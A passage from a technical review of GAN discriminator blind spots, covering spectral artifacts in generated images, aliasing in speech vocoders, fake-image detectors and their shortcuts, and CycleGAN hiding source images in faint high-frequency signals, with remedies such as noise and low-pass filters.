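The two groups also altered the images differently. Chen and colleagues made waves stronger or weaker without moving them, so edges stayed in place. Li and colleagues removed waves or brought in waves from another picture, which didn't line up with the objects. A discriminator may react to misplaced edges and still be insensitive to the amount of power at each frequency. Comparing two kinds of replacement partly controls for this, since both are misplaced, but generated detail could differ from real detail in arrangement as well as power.

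A large drop in the discriminator's score does not imply that the score's slope is useful for training the generator. The discriminator might easily reject an image for its bad texture even if the slope does not point towards good texture.

An improvement in FID is also weak evidence for the diagnosis behind a remedy, because remedies based on nearly opposite diagnoses can both improve it. Li and colleagues combined their filter with Chen and colleagues' spectral classifier, which was meant to make the discriminator *more* sensitive to the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, SNGAN's FID was 20.05 by default, 18.54 with the filter, 16.73 with the spectral classifier and 15.40 with both.

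### Testing the two networks separately

Schwarz and colleagues came closest to measuring the critic in advance, because they tested discriminators without a generator before training full GANs. They also tested generators without a discriminator.

To test the generator, they trained it with pixel error to turn each of ten random inputs into its own assigned image. To test the discriminator, they replaced the generator with ten sets of adjustable pixels, each with a label that tied it to one real image. Training moved these pixels directly along the discriminator's gradient while the discriminator continued to learn. In the first-order formula, this replaces the generator's kernel, K, with one that lets every pixel move independently, so a bias against some frequencies would have to come from the discriminator.

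In photographs, the highest frequencies are also the weakest, so photographs alone cannot show whether a network has trouble with high frequencies or with weak ones. Schwarz and colleagues therefore made artificial 64-pixel images from randomly positioned waves, with two equal peaks in power at around 0.1 and 0.8 of the Nyquist frequency. If the network had trouble with high frequencies, the higher-frequency peak should take longer to appear, whereas if it had trouble with weak ones, the errors should collect between the peaks, where there was little power.

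The results depended on the generator's upsampling method. Generators that averaged neighboring values learned the low peak first and never reproduced the high one properly. Those that copied the nearest value learned the high peak late. Those that inserted zeros learned both peaks at about the same speed but added checkerboard artifacts. Generators that used *reshaping*, which fills the larger grid with values from several smaller ones, also added these artifacts.

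Schwarz and colleagues found large differences in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of accuracy on which an extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. On the artificial images, averaging scored 21.1 decibels, copying 30.7, and the other two methods 38.6. On these images, the penalty on the logarithm of the spectrum did not help the generators that averaged neighbors, although it had removed the checkerboard artifacts. A filter can apparently remove an unwanted pattern more easily than it can restore detail that upsampling keeps suppressing.

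With every downsampling method tested, the pixels acquired both peaks at about the same pace, and the errors collected between the peaks. Changing the number of training images did not change this pattern. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that discriminators have difficulty with low magnitude, and that this causes their difficulty with high frequencies in photographs.

The reason may be much the same as for pixel error. A given proportional error changes the image far less in a weak wave than in a strong one, so learning to detect errors in weak waves does little to improve the discriminator, and errors in stronger waves can easily mask them.

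Chen and colleagues were still partly right, because downsampling did damage the images, though not specifically at high frequencies. On 64-pixel faces, guidance from discriminators that downsampled produced images with visible artifacts and an accuracy of 24.2 to 25.5 decibels, compared with 28.1 for a fully connected network that did not downsample.

Schwarz and colleagues then used the same setup to compare remedies, including the *spectral discriminator* that Jung and Keuper proposed. It computes an image's reduced spectrum and passes it through a single layer to get a second score. This adds only 726 parameters for a 1,024-pixel image. The spectral discriminator corrected the spectrum far better than a wavelet-based discriminator or the method of Chen and colleagues, which only gives more weight to images with unrealistic spectra.

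Using the reduced spectrum often made the images worse. For one discriminator, accuracy on the artificial images fell from 23.3 to 15.6 decibels. Because the reduced spectrum omits where the waves fall, its gradient can push an image towards the right amount of texture in the wrong places. Using the full Fourier transform avoided this problem and raised accuracy on faces from 31.6 to 53.9 decibels in one comparison. But it required a fully connected network, which becomes impractically large for big images. A convolutional version lost the benefit.

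### Do the separate tests predict full training?

Schwarz and colleagues next trained a small version of Progressive GAN on 64-pixel faces and 128-pixel cats. They measured the remaining error with the same kind of classifier that had detected StyleGAN2's faces. With the ordinary discriminator, the classifier was right 72% of the time on faces and 88% on cats. Adding the spectral discriminator reduced both figures to 62%. With the other two remedies, accuracy was 73% on faces and between 74% and 77% on cats. The separate tests had therefore correctly identified the best remedy.

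The results on artificial images were a less reliable guide to upsampling. Generators that averaged neighbors had done worst on those images, but with the spectral discriminator their faces were the hardest to detect, at 57%. Photographs have little high-frequency power, so a generator that produces little of it suits them. StyleGAN2 has too much high-frequency power, with a sharp peak at the highest frequencies, even though it also averages neighbors and by the same reasoning should have too little. Schwarz and colleagues note the conflict but do not identify what causes the peak.

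They then continued training three existing StyleGAN2 models with the spectral discriminator added. Accuracy in the table is the classifier's, so lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces, 1,024 pixels) | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| LSUN Cats (256 pixels) | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| AFHQ Dog (512 pixels) | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |

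The spectrum improved most on dogs, where FID also worsened most. The extra training mainly changed the backgrounds of the pictures and made them visibly worse. On faces, both FID and the peak barely changed. The classifier's test set contained only 200 images, so the smaller changes in accuracy are uncertain by a few percentage points. The extra training was also fairly short, at 2.5 million images compared with 15 million for the small GANs, and a longer run might have achieved more.

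Low classifier accuracy does not guarantee a correct spectrum, because the classifier reduces each image's high frequencies to the parameters of a fitted curve. When Schwarz and colleagues applied it to SNGAN, its accuracy was 59% with wavelets and 58% with the spectral discriminator, although the plotted spectra matched those of real images noticeably better with the spectral discriminator.

The discriminator test correctly predicted where errors would appear after full training. A discriminator that corrects weak waves poorly should leave errors in the fine texture of photographs, and the full GANs had errors there. But researchers had already reported those errors, and the test did not predict their direction. The full GANs also trained only on photographs, so their results cannot confirm that the cause is low magnitude rather than high frequency. A stronger test would train full GANs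 on the artificial images and check whether the errors again collected between the peaks.

These image studies cover GANs only up to StyleGAN2, so they do not establish whether the gap persists in current GANs. They also do not cover *adversarial distillation*, in which developers train a faster version of a diffusion model partly against a discriminator. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. Many of them work on a compressed version of the image and leave the finest texture to a separate decoder, so the results may not carry over.

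### Aliasing in speech GANs

With speech, one can calculate part of the discriminator's distortion before training. A *vocoder* is a network that turns a rough description of speech into a waveform, and many vocoders are GANs. Their discriminators often score a shortened copy of the waveform, because the lower frequencies matter most to listeners. The simplest way to shorten it is to keep only every eighth sample, for example.

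Keeping every eighth sample of a recording with 22,050 samples per second leaves about 2,756 per second. That rate can represent tones only up to half its value, or 1,378 Hz. The remaining samples of a 2,000 Hz tone therefore match those of a tone at 2,756 − 2,000 = 756 Hz. Any discriminator that receives only this reduced copy will give the two tones the same score, however long it trains, so swapping one for the other is in its null space.

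Bak, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Avocodo*, linked this kind of aliasing to errors in pitch. They trained HiFi-GAN, a widely used vocoder, on singing and found that it failed to reproduce notes above 750 Hz. Some of HiFi-GAN's discriminators keep one sample in eleven. At 22,050 Hz, the first two overtones of an 800 Hz note, at 1,600 and 2,400 Hz, would then appear at about 405 and 395 Hz, well below the note itself. We can calculate which sounds such a discriminator will confuse, but not which mistakes the vocoder will make, because other discriminators may still distinguish those sounds and vocoders usually also train on a loss that compares spectrograms directly.

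Avocodo passes the waveform through a bank of filters that separates it into frequency bands before shortening it, which largely prevents aliasing. Bak and colleagues compared discriminators while keeping the generator the same. On a five-point scale, listeners rated speech from vocoders trained with two conventional discriminators 3.74 and 3.68 on average, and speech from those trained with Avocodo's two 4.16 and 4.13. The new discriminators also differed in other ways, including scoring the generator's intermediate outputs, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement.

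*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) located the problem in the generator instead. Zero insertion copies low frequencies into higher bands, as it does in images. The generator's nonlinear steps also create overtones too high for the sampling rate, which fold back to lower frequencies. Gu and colleagues measured both effects by passing synthetic tones through individual components. The unwanted frequencies were on average 21.7 decibels below the tones and their overtones in an untrained layer with zero insertion, and 53.9 decibels below in the replacement Gu and colleagues proposed.

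They kept conventional discriminators, including the type that takes evenly spaced samples without filtering. Listeners still gave their smaller vocoder an average of 68 points out of 100 on one test set of singing, compared with 56 for HiFi-GAN and 51 for a same-sized version of BigVGAN, a later vocoder. A large improvement was therefore possible without fixing the discriminator's downsampling.

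In *JenGAN*, Cho, Lee and Jung (2024) discouraged aliasing during training by shifting the signal slightly in time before each block of the network and shifting it back afterwards. They compared using this method in the generator, the discriminators and both, on only 1% of a 24-hour speech dataset. HiFi-GAN's pitch error was 43.0 without the method, 43.2 with it in the generator alone, 42.3 with it in the discriminators alone and 35.6 with it in both.

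## Fake-image detectors as evidence of what training missed

Researchers have built many classifiers like the one that detected StyleGAN2's faces. Such a *detector* does the same job as a discriminator, but it trains only after the generator is finished. Any difference it uses to tell generated images from real ones is one that training against the discriminator failed to remove, so existing detectors might already provide a list of what discriminators miss.

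### What a detector's success implies

At the ideal end point that Goodfellow and colleagues described, no detector can do better than guess. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + TV/2,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a detector is right 99% of the time on new images, TV must be at least 0.98. The difference may still be invisible, because TV depends on how reliably the two sets differ, however small the difference is.

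A difference that remains in generated images is not necessarily a blind spot of the discriminator. It might come from how the images were collected or saved, or the generator might have been unable to remove it. The discriminator might also have detected it without giving the generator a useful gradient. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in practice, the discriminator can often still recognize generated images when GAN training stops. The detector also has an easier task, since it is trained on images from a finished generator while the discriminator has to keep up with a changing one.

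To infer a blind spot, we would need real and generated images that match in everything but their origin, a generator that can produce the missing feature, and evidence that the original discriminator's score barely responds to that feature. Detector studies rarely test the original discriminator, so they usually don't establish the last condition.

### Detectors that use frequency

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on 20,000 images, half real faces and half faces generated by StyleGAN, and tested it on 10,000 others. It classified 76% of the test images correctly when it used pixel values, and all of them when it used the strengths of each image's frequencies.

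They also trained three StyleGANs on bedroom images, differing only in how they smoothed the image after upsampling. The linear frequency classifier's accuracy was 98% when the generator copied the nearest value, 86% with StyleGAN's standard filter and 84% with a wider one. But a small nonlinear network detected images from all three with 100% accuracy. Smoothing made the trace harder to find but didn't remove it, and training against the discriminator didn't remove what remained in any of the three cases.

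The detector in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* needs only two numbers per image. It takes the reduced spectrum, here the average strength c instead of the average power at each frequency k, and fits

c(k) ≈ b₁ · (k / 0.75)^b₂

to the part of the curve above 0.75. Here b₁ is the amount of fine texture and b₂ is how quickly it fades. In real photographs, b₂ was initially about −4, which would reduce the strength to 32% between 0.75 and 1. For most generators b₂ was between −1 and 0, which leaves at least 75%. To classify a new image, the detector finds the five training images with the most similar values and takes a majority vote.

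With about 100 training images from each source, the detector was right 99.2% of the time on images 1,024 pixels wide. Accuracy was 88.8% at 256 pixels, where there are fewer high frequencies to measure. It also fell to 83.9% on the large images after moderate JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The evidence on VQ-VAE2, which trains without a discriminator, is weaker than the overall accuracy suggests, because only 17 of its large images were available, 8 for training and 9 for testing.

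### A detector that transfers between generators

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on 720,000 images, half real and half from Progressive GANs, and tested it on 11 generators. They measured *average precision*, which is 100% if the detector ranks every generated image as more likely to be fake than every real one, and about 50% if it ranks the images at random. The detector scored 99.6% on StyleGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN, a larger model that generates many kinds of object. When StyleGAN2 came out, the same detector scored 99.1% on it without retraining.

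The detector also scored 98.2% and 98.4% on two generators, CRN and IMLE, that had trained without a discriminator. Both used a *perceptual loss*, which compares the generated image with a target by passing both through a frozen image-recognition network. All 11 generators combine upsampling with convolutions, so the traces they share could easily come from that design. If so, training with either a discriminator or the frozen network didn't remove the traces, but the experiment cannot show why.

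The shared traces probably extend beyond the finest texture to lower frequencies, since the detector still recognized Progressive GAN images perfectly after blurring. A search for blind spots only at the highest frequencies would miss those lower-frequency traces.

### Diffusion models as a control

A diffusion model's core training has no discriminator. The network receives an image with added noise, predicts the noise, and trains on the squared error of that prediction. If discriminators were the only source of spectral traces, images from these models should have none.

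*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same dataset of bedrooms. The average spectrum of every GAN contained a regular grid of peaks, and four of the five also had too much power at the highest frequencies. The four diffusion models that generate pixels directly had almost no grid but too little high-frequency power.

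Ricker and colleagues attribute this deficit to the training objective. Fine detail appears only in the last denoising steps, which are the hardest to predict, and the usual objective gives those steps less weight than maximum likelihood would. In one model with 1,000 denoising steps, the spectrum was closest to that of real images about 10 steps before the end, while the image was still visibly noisy. The last steps then removed too much high-frequency power. Using more denoising steps reduced the deficit.

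Detectors trained on diffusion images transfer to GAN images much better than the reverse. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real photographs, a detector trained on all five GANs caught 26% of the diffusion images, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94% of the GAN images. Ricker and colleagues infer that the two families share some traces and that GANs leave additional, more obvious ones, which a detector trained on GANs learns instead. The shared traces would then arise even without a discriminator. But one of the five diffusion models used a discriminator in part of its training, and the detector could have learned GAN-like traces from that model.

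Some diffusion models also leave a grid in their images. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) found strong peaks in the spectra of images from GLIDE, which does not use a compressed representation with a separate decoder. The peaks were much weaker in ADM and DALL·E 2. A generator can therefore leave either kind of trace without being trained against a discriminator.

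### Decoders trained with a discriminator

The exception in Ricker and colleagues' comparison was a *latent diffusion model*, which denoises a compressed image, or latent, and then uses a decoder to produce the pixels. Stable Diffusion has this design. Developers train the decoder beforehand, together with the encoder that compresses images. They train the decoder to match the original image, and usually also to minimize a perceptual loss and fool a *patch discriminator*, which judges small areas of the picture separately. The latent model's images had a weaker version of the grid seen in GAN images, and excess power at the highest frequencies. Ricker and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained decoder caused these artifacts.

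The artifacts do seem to come from the decoder, but its discriminator may not be the cause. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), two latent models whose decoders enlarge the latent by a factor of 4 had spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and a third, with a factor of 8, had them at multiples of 1/8. One could predict these positions from the decoder's architecture without measuring any critic. The third case is less certain because the model was trained on photographs from LSUN, whose bedroom images carry an 8-pixel grid from JPEG compression that could also produce peaks at multiples of 1/8.

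The decoder's losses can also conflict. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, argue that the latent has little room for random sensor noise and that squared error favors leaving the noise out. Suppose the noise has variance σ². A decoder that omits it has an expected squared error of σ² per pixel, while one that adds realistic noise has an error of 2σ², because the new noise does not match the old. Even if the discriminator could detect the missing noise, its loss would have to outweigh this penalty to make the decoder add noise.

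*VIVAT* (2025), a study of artifacts in these autoencoders, reports that adversarial losses reduce blur but often introduce other artifacts. Training a decoder with and without its discriminator, keeping everything else fixed, would show how much of the trace the discriminator adds or removes. Comparing pixel and latent models does not show this, because they also differ in architecture and in their other losses.

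### Adding a discriminator to a finished diffusion model

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on pixel diffusion models in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*. They continued training existing models on the same data, with and without an added discriminator, and fitted each spectrum with power proportional to 1/f^α, where f is frequency. In real photographs α was about 2.19, so power falls by a factor of 4.6 whenever frequency doubles. For a model called DeCo, α was 2.59 without the discriminator (a factor of 6.0) and 2.24 with it (a factor of 4.7).

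FID also improved, from 33.3 to 28.6. A perceptual loss added high-frequency power too, but it made the colors duller and raised FID to 34.1. So in this case squared error caused the deficit in high-frequency power, and a discriminator corrected most of it.

This is consistent with the evidence that discriminators miss very fine texture. Lin and colleagues' high-frequency band runs from about 0.35 to 0.71 on the reduced spectrum's scale, whereas the two-number detector uses only frequencies above 0.75. Their discriminator was also unusual because it used features from DINOv2, a large image-recognition network trained beforehand. With discriminators trained from scratch, FID barely improved.

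Adding a discriminator to two latent models did not improve their texture. The share of power in the high-frequency band went from 2.2% to 2.3% in one and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the other. Lin and colleagues kept the decoders frozen and found that, for one of them, changes to the latent produced 3.5 to 11 times less high-frequency response than equivalent changes to pixels. This is a small K in the first-order formula, meaning that the generator hardly varies the feature that needs correcting. But the discriminator in these two runs received only latents, so its slope may also have contained little information about texture.

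Upsampling and squared error can produce spectral traces without a discriminator, so the evidence does not support the claim that discriminators are their general cause. Schwarz and colleagues' tests still suggest that a discriminator may fail to correct these traces, but a detector's success alone does not show whether the discriminator failed or the generator could not respond to its feedback.

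### Compression, image size and other shortcuts

Some detectors may have relied on file format rather than generator traces. Cameras usually save photographs as JPEG files, while researchers often save generated images without compression, so a detector can succeed by recognizing JPEG artifacts. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues tested four GAN detectors on original files and then on images that had all been resized and compressed. The best detector's average accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. We can't tell from this drop how much the detector had relied on file format, because resizing and compression also erase generator traces.

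A generator can also learn compression artifacts from its training data. In the 2023 study, Corvi and colleagues found JPEG's 8-pixel grid in images from two diffusion models trained on LSUN bedrooms, where every photograph had been JPEG-compressed. A detector that compared the models' output with uncompressed photographs would find a clear difference, but a critic trained on the LSUN photographs would not have penalized the grid.

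Image size causes a similar problem. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) examined a detector whose generated training images were all 256 pixels wide, while many of the real ones were larger. Training cropped the images at random and resized every crop to 256 pixels, so the generated crops were only enlarged, while many real ones were shrunk. The detector learned to use this difference, and resizing an image could change the detector's verdict.

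To solve this, they passed 179,257 real photographs through a latent diffusion model's encoder and decoder, without any denoising, and trained a detector to tell each photograph from its reconstruction. The photograph and its reconstruction have the same subject, size and shape, so they differ mostly in the traces left by the decoder. The detector matched and often outperformed the best existing ones on images from later latent diffusion models.

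This is also the clearest case for inferring what training missed, because the decoder's own patch discriminator was trained on the same task of telling photographs from their reconstructions. Training against that discriminator left differences that another network could detect. It is still unclear whether the discriminator was insensitive to those differences or the other losses outweighed its signal.

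### Detection in 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that many detectors rely on traces left by the decoder. Nebioglu and colleagues used 30,000 photographs and versions with one area replaced by a latent diffusion model, all saved in the same JPEG format. The model passes the whole picture through its autoencoder, so the background outside the replaced area also changes slightly. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the shift in the background's spectrum, and the denoising steps added less than 2%. One detector labeled 91% of real photographs as fake after they had passed through only the autoencoder.

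On these partly generated images, DDA and B-Free, two research detectors built to avoid dataset shortcuts, were right 98% and 97% of the time, and two commercial services were right 91% and 93% of the time. On matched images with the same generated content but much less of the decoder's trace, accuracy fell to between 55% and 58% for DDA and both commercial services, and to 81% for B-Free. A detector can therefore score well on a standard benchmark by responding much more to the autoencoder's traces than to the generated content.

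This kind of trace is also specific to its decoder. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the reconstruction method with two autoencoders and found that each detector worked on generators that shared its autoencoder but had difficulty with others. Pixel diffusion models have no such decoder, so detectors that depend on one may do worse on them.

Nebioglu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2 in their tests. These generators were several years old by 2026, so the accuracy figures from the tests may not apply to the newest ones.

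### Could a detector's features serve as an advance list?

The StyleGAN2 result comes closest to a forecast, because the detector existed before Wang and colleagues could test it on that model. Its success implied that the next GAN of a similar design would keep traces found in earlier ones. But the detector is a large network, and its score does not show which feature it used or the direction of the change.

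Frequency detectors are easier to interpret, but their features can reverse between generators. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues tested a detector that uses an image's spectrum and had been trained only on Progressive GAN. They measured the chance that it rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 50% for guessing. On uncompressed images from StyleGAN3, a model designed to reduce aliasing, it was 4.4%. The detector had found a real difference between the two sets but ranked them in the wrong order, so a forecast that StyleGAN3 would have the same spectral excess as Progressive GAN would have failed.

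The traces also vary enough to identify their source. Frank and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a bedroom image was real and, if not, which of four GANs had made it. The network was right 99.6% of the time. A detector's features therefore describe a particular combination of generator, critic and training data, and there is no simple way to separate out the critic's contribution.

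Knowing the feature does not guarantee that a better critic can remove it. Frank and colleagues added a second discriminator that used frequencies, but it either had no effect or made training collapse. The later spectral discriminators did correct part of the error. If such a correction works, the feature is no longer a blind spot to expect in the next generator.

A detector's features can suggest what to measure in a new discriminator of similar design, but they don't show what that discriminator will miss. To use a feature to predict what the generator will exploit, a researcher would have to change that feature in real images, check that the discriminator's score doesn't change, and separately establish which way the generator tends to err.

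## Image translation networks that hide the source picture in faint noise

Some of a discriminator's blind spots follow directly from its architecture, so one can predict them before training. A good place to test this is *image-to-image translation*, in which a network turns one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph or an aerial photograph into a map.

### The receptive field of a patch discriminator

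*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of pictures. Its generator trains on two losses. The first is the *L1 loss*, the average absolute difference between output and target pixels. It gets the broad layout right but leaves the picture blurry, because a blurred edge keeps the expected error low when the edge's exact position is uncertain. The second comes from a patch discriminator, which scores each square of N×N pixels together with the matching part of the input, then averages the scores.

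N is the side of the discriminator's *receptive field*, the area of the picture that can affect any one of its scores. The average does not depend on how distant squares fit together, so the discriminator cannot learn to compare them. When N is 1, for example, shuffling all the pixels that share an input label does not change the score. A one-pixel discriminator can therefore correct colors but not blur. Raising N to 16 lets it correct blur, but it still cannot directly compare areas more than 16 pixels apart.

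Isola and colleagues tried four sizes on 256-pixel street scenes, which the generator made from label maps that color each pixel by class, such as road, car or building. They scored the results by running a standard recognition network on the generated scenes and comparing its labels with the original ones. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. For each class, *intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that both sets of labels assign to the class divided by the area that either assigns to it. The IoU scores here are averaged over classes.

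| Receptive field | Per-pixel accuracy | IoU | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.39 | 0.10 | More varied colors, still blurry |
| 16 pixels | 0.65 | 0.17 | Sharp up close, with tiling artifacts |
| 70 pixels | 0.66 | 0.17 | Sharp, with less tiling |
| 286 pixels (whole image) | 0.42 | 0.11 | Similar to 70 pixels |

Real photographs scored 0.80 and 0.21, and a generator trained on the L1 loss alone scored 0.42 and 0.11.

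The two smallest discriminators behaved as the architecture implies. With the one-pixel discriminator, a bus that the L1 loss had left gray turned red, but it was no sharper. With the 16-pixel discriminator, the flaws appeared at scales larger than its 16-pixel squares. That size implies only the scale of the flaw, not that it will be tiling rather than, for example, a road that fails to line up.

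The receptive field limits what a discriminator can correct, but a discriminator may correct much less than that. The discriminator with the largest receptive field could compare any two parts of the picture, yet its generator scored far worse than the one trained with 70-pixel squares. Isola and colleagues suggest that this discriminator was harder to train because it was deeper and had more parameters.

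### CycleGAN's two demands

Matched pairs of images are often unavailable. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which can learn from separate sets of aerial photographs and maps. It trains one generator, F, to turn photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Each generator has its own discriminator with a 70-pixel receptive field.

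The first demand is that F's outputs look like real maps to the discriminator. This isn't enough, because F could give every photograph the map of some other place and its outputs would still look right as a set. The second demand, *cycle consistency*, is that G can recover the original photograph x from the map. Training penalizes the difference

‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁,

which is the L1 loss between the photograph and its reconstruction. It does the same for maps that go through G and then F, and gives both penalties a weight of 10 relative to the discriminators' losses.

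The two demands conflict because a map has less detail than a photograph. Suppose two photographs differ only in one roof, which is black in the first and white in the second, and a proper map shows both roofs in the same gray. If F draws proper maps, it produces the same map for both photographs, so G has to return the same photograph for both. Whatever shade G gives the roof, its errors on the two photographs add up to at least the difference between black and white. Training can bring the total below that difference only by making the maps differ. The discriminator doesn't penalize a faint enough difference, because it receives each map without its photograph and checks only whether the map looks real.

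A faint difference can hold a lot of information. A 256-by-256-pixel color map has 196,608 color values. Raising some of them by one level out of 256 and leaving the others unchanged would be invisible, but it could store about 24 kilobytes, enough for a JPEG copy of the photograph.

Zhu and colleagues reported that reconstructions were often close to the originals, even for maps and aerial photographs, where one kind of image is much more varied than the other. They treated this as a finding about reconstruction quality and did not explain where the missing detail came from.

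### Finding the hidden signal

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found the explanation in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. (*Steganography* means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid gray, but the dots reappeared in exactly the right places in the reconstructed photograph. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result.

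To find where the information was, they amplified the contrast within each small neighborhood of the map. Areas that had looked blank contained a fine texture, which did not appear in a real map after the same treatment.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much damage as far stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise smoothed over a couple of pixels, so that neighboring pixels changed together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a weak, high-frequency signal rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

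Chu and colleagues also examined how the signal was organized. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, in two places, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artifacts. The changes to the map extended well beyond the trees, although G could still reconstruct a tree from the nearby pixels alone. Adding the same change to the map of a different place did not always produce a tree, so the signal depends partly on the rest of the picture.

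### The link to adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, and usually invisibly, so that a network produces an output someone has chosen. Chu and colleagues showed that G is very vulnerable to these. They used gradient descent to adjust a map's pixels until G turned the map into a chosen photograph of an unrelated place. This worked for almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

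This attack minimizes ‖G(y) − x‖ over the map y. The cycle loss has the same form, except that F produces the map. Training CycleGAN therefore amounts to training F to attack G. In an ordinary attack the target network stays fixed, but here G trains on the same loss and becomes easier to attack. Chu and colleagues found that the alteration needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on.

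This also limits what one could learn by testing the networks in advance. G becomes sensitive to faint patterns through the joint training, so an untrained or separately trained G would be less sensitive to them.

### When an insensitivity becomes a channel

Let a be the strength of some faint pattern in the generated map. As a rough first-order model, each training step changes a in proportion to d + 10c, where d is the push from the discriminator and c is the push from the cycle loss. If the discriminator barely responds to the pattern, d is close to zero. Without a cycle loss, c is also zero, so the pattern stays at whatever strength the generator's architecture gives it and is a harmless residue, like the faint upsampling traces in ordinary GAN images. With a cycle loss, c is positive whenever a stronger pattern would help G recover the photograph. The pattern then comes to carry information,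 and it grows until the discriminator starts to penalize it.

A forecast therefore needs the whole objective, not just the critic. The cycle loss determines what the signal contains, mainly detail that the photograph has and the map lacks. The signal can go wherever the discriminator is insensitive, which is probably in faint, fine texture, because discriminators tend to correct weak frequencies poorly. One could have made both predictions before training, but Chu and colleagues worked backwards from the reconstructions. They also did not measure how the discriminator responds to the signal, so the discriminator may have detected it to some extent but been outweighed by the cycle loss.

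In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) found signs of hidden signals in two other translation networks trained with a cycle loss, UNIT and a modified MUNIT. They also found such signs in CycleGAN on a task where hiding is unnecessary. The network had to replace one animated actor with another in the same pose against the same background, so every picture had an exact counterpart. Its reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a version trained to resist noise. A forecast based only on which set of images has more detail would have missed this case. Hiding the original is presumably easier to learn than translating it correctly.

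Hidden signals also let real errors go uncorrected. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' examples, CycleGAN labeled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows the network StarGAN losing a portrait's wrinkles and moles when it added glasses, then restoring them when it removed the glasses. When Gao and colleagues asked for a different second edit, the network tended to return the original face instead.

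### Noise and low-pass filters

The simplest remedy is to slightly damage the translated picture before the second generator receives it, so that a faint signal no longer helps. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by adding random noise. They also tried an extra discriminator that receives a picture and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the reconstruction. This makes faults easier to detect because both pictures have the same content.

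The researchers measured this hiding on a video game dataset, where the network turns frames into label maps with a fixed palette. They changed every pixel of the generated label map to the nearest palette color, which erases faint signals, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. The error rose by 27.4 for ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the extra discriminator, which still let the network hide some road markings.

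These versions also used a lower cycle loss weight than ordinary CycleGAN, which may account for some of the improvement. On aerial photographs and maps, where the noise version kept the same weight of 10, the figure fell less, from 21.8 to 12.3.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used a low-pass filter instead. Their CycleGAN turned drawn masks marking the positions of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images. In one bad case, the image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator recovered almost the entire mask from it. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator did little to prevent this because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real.

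Their filter removes the highest 50% of frequencies from the image before reconstruction. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image, so the filter doesn't prevent the generator from learning fine texture. They trained a separate network on only the synthetic images and reconstructed masks to find nuclei, then tested it on real images. Precision is the percentage of detections that are correct, recall is the percentage of real nuclei found, and F1 combines the two. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real nucleus reaches the threshold.

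| Treatment before reconstruction | Precision (IoU 0.5) | Recall (IoU 0.5) | F1 (IoU 0.5) | F1 (IoU 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The filter helped most at the stricter threshold. Adding noise also appeared to stop the hiding, but it made training unstable, and F1 varied widely across the three runs. With the denoising network, some reconstructed masks still contained nuclei that were absent from the image. On a second, more uniform dataset, which had less hiding to begin with, the filter raised F1 only from 92.1 to 94.1 at the looser threshold.

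With the filter, the generated images still differed from the original masks, but the reconstructed masks now showed the same differences. This was enough for Utz and colleagues, who needed images and masks that matched each other.

### Can the signal move to other frequencies?

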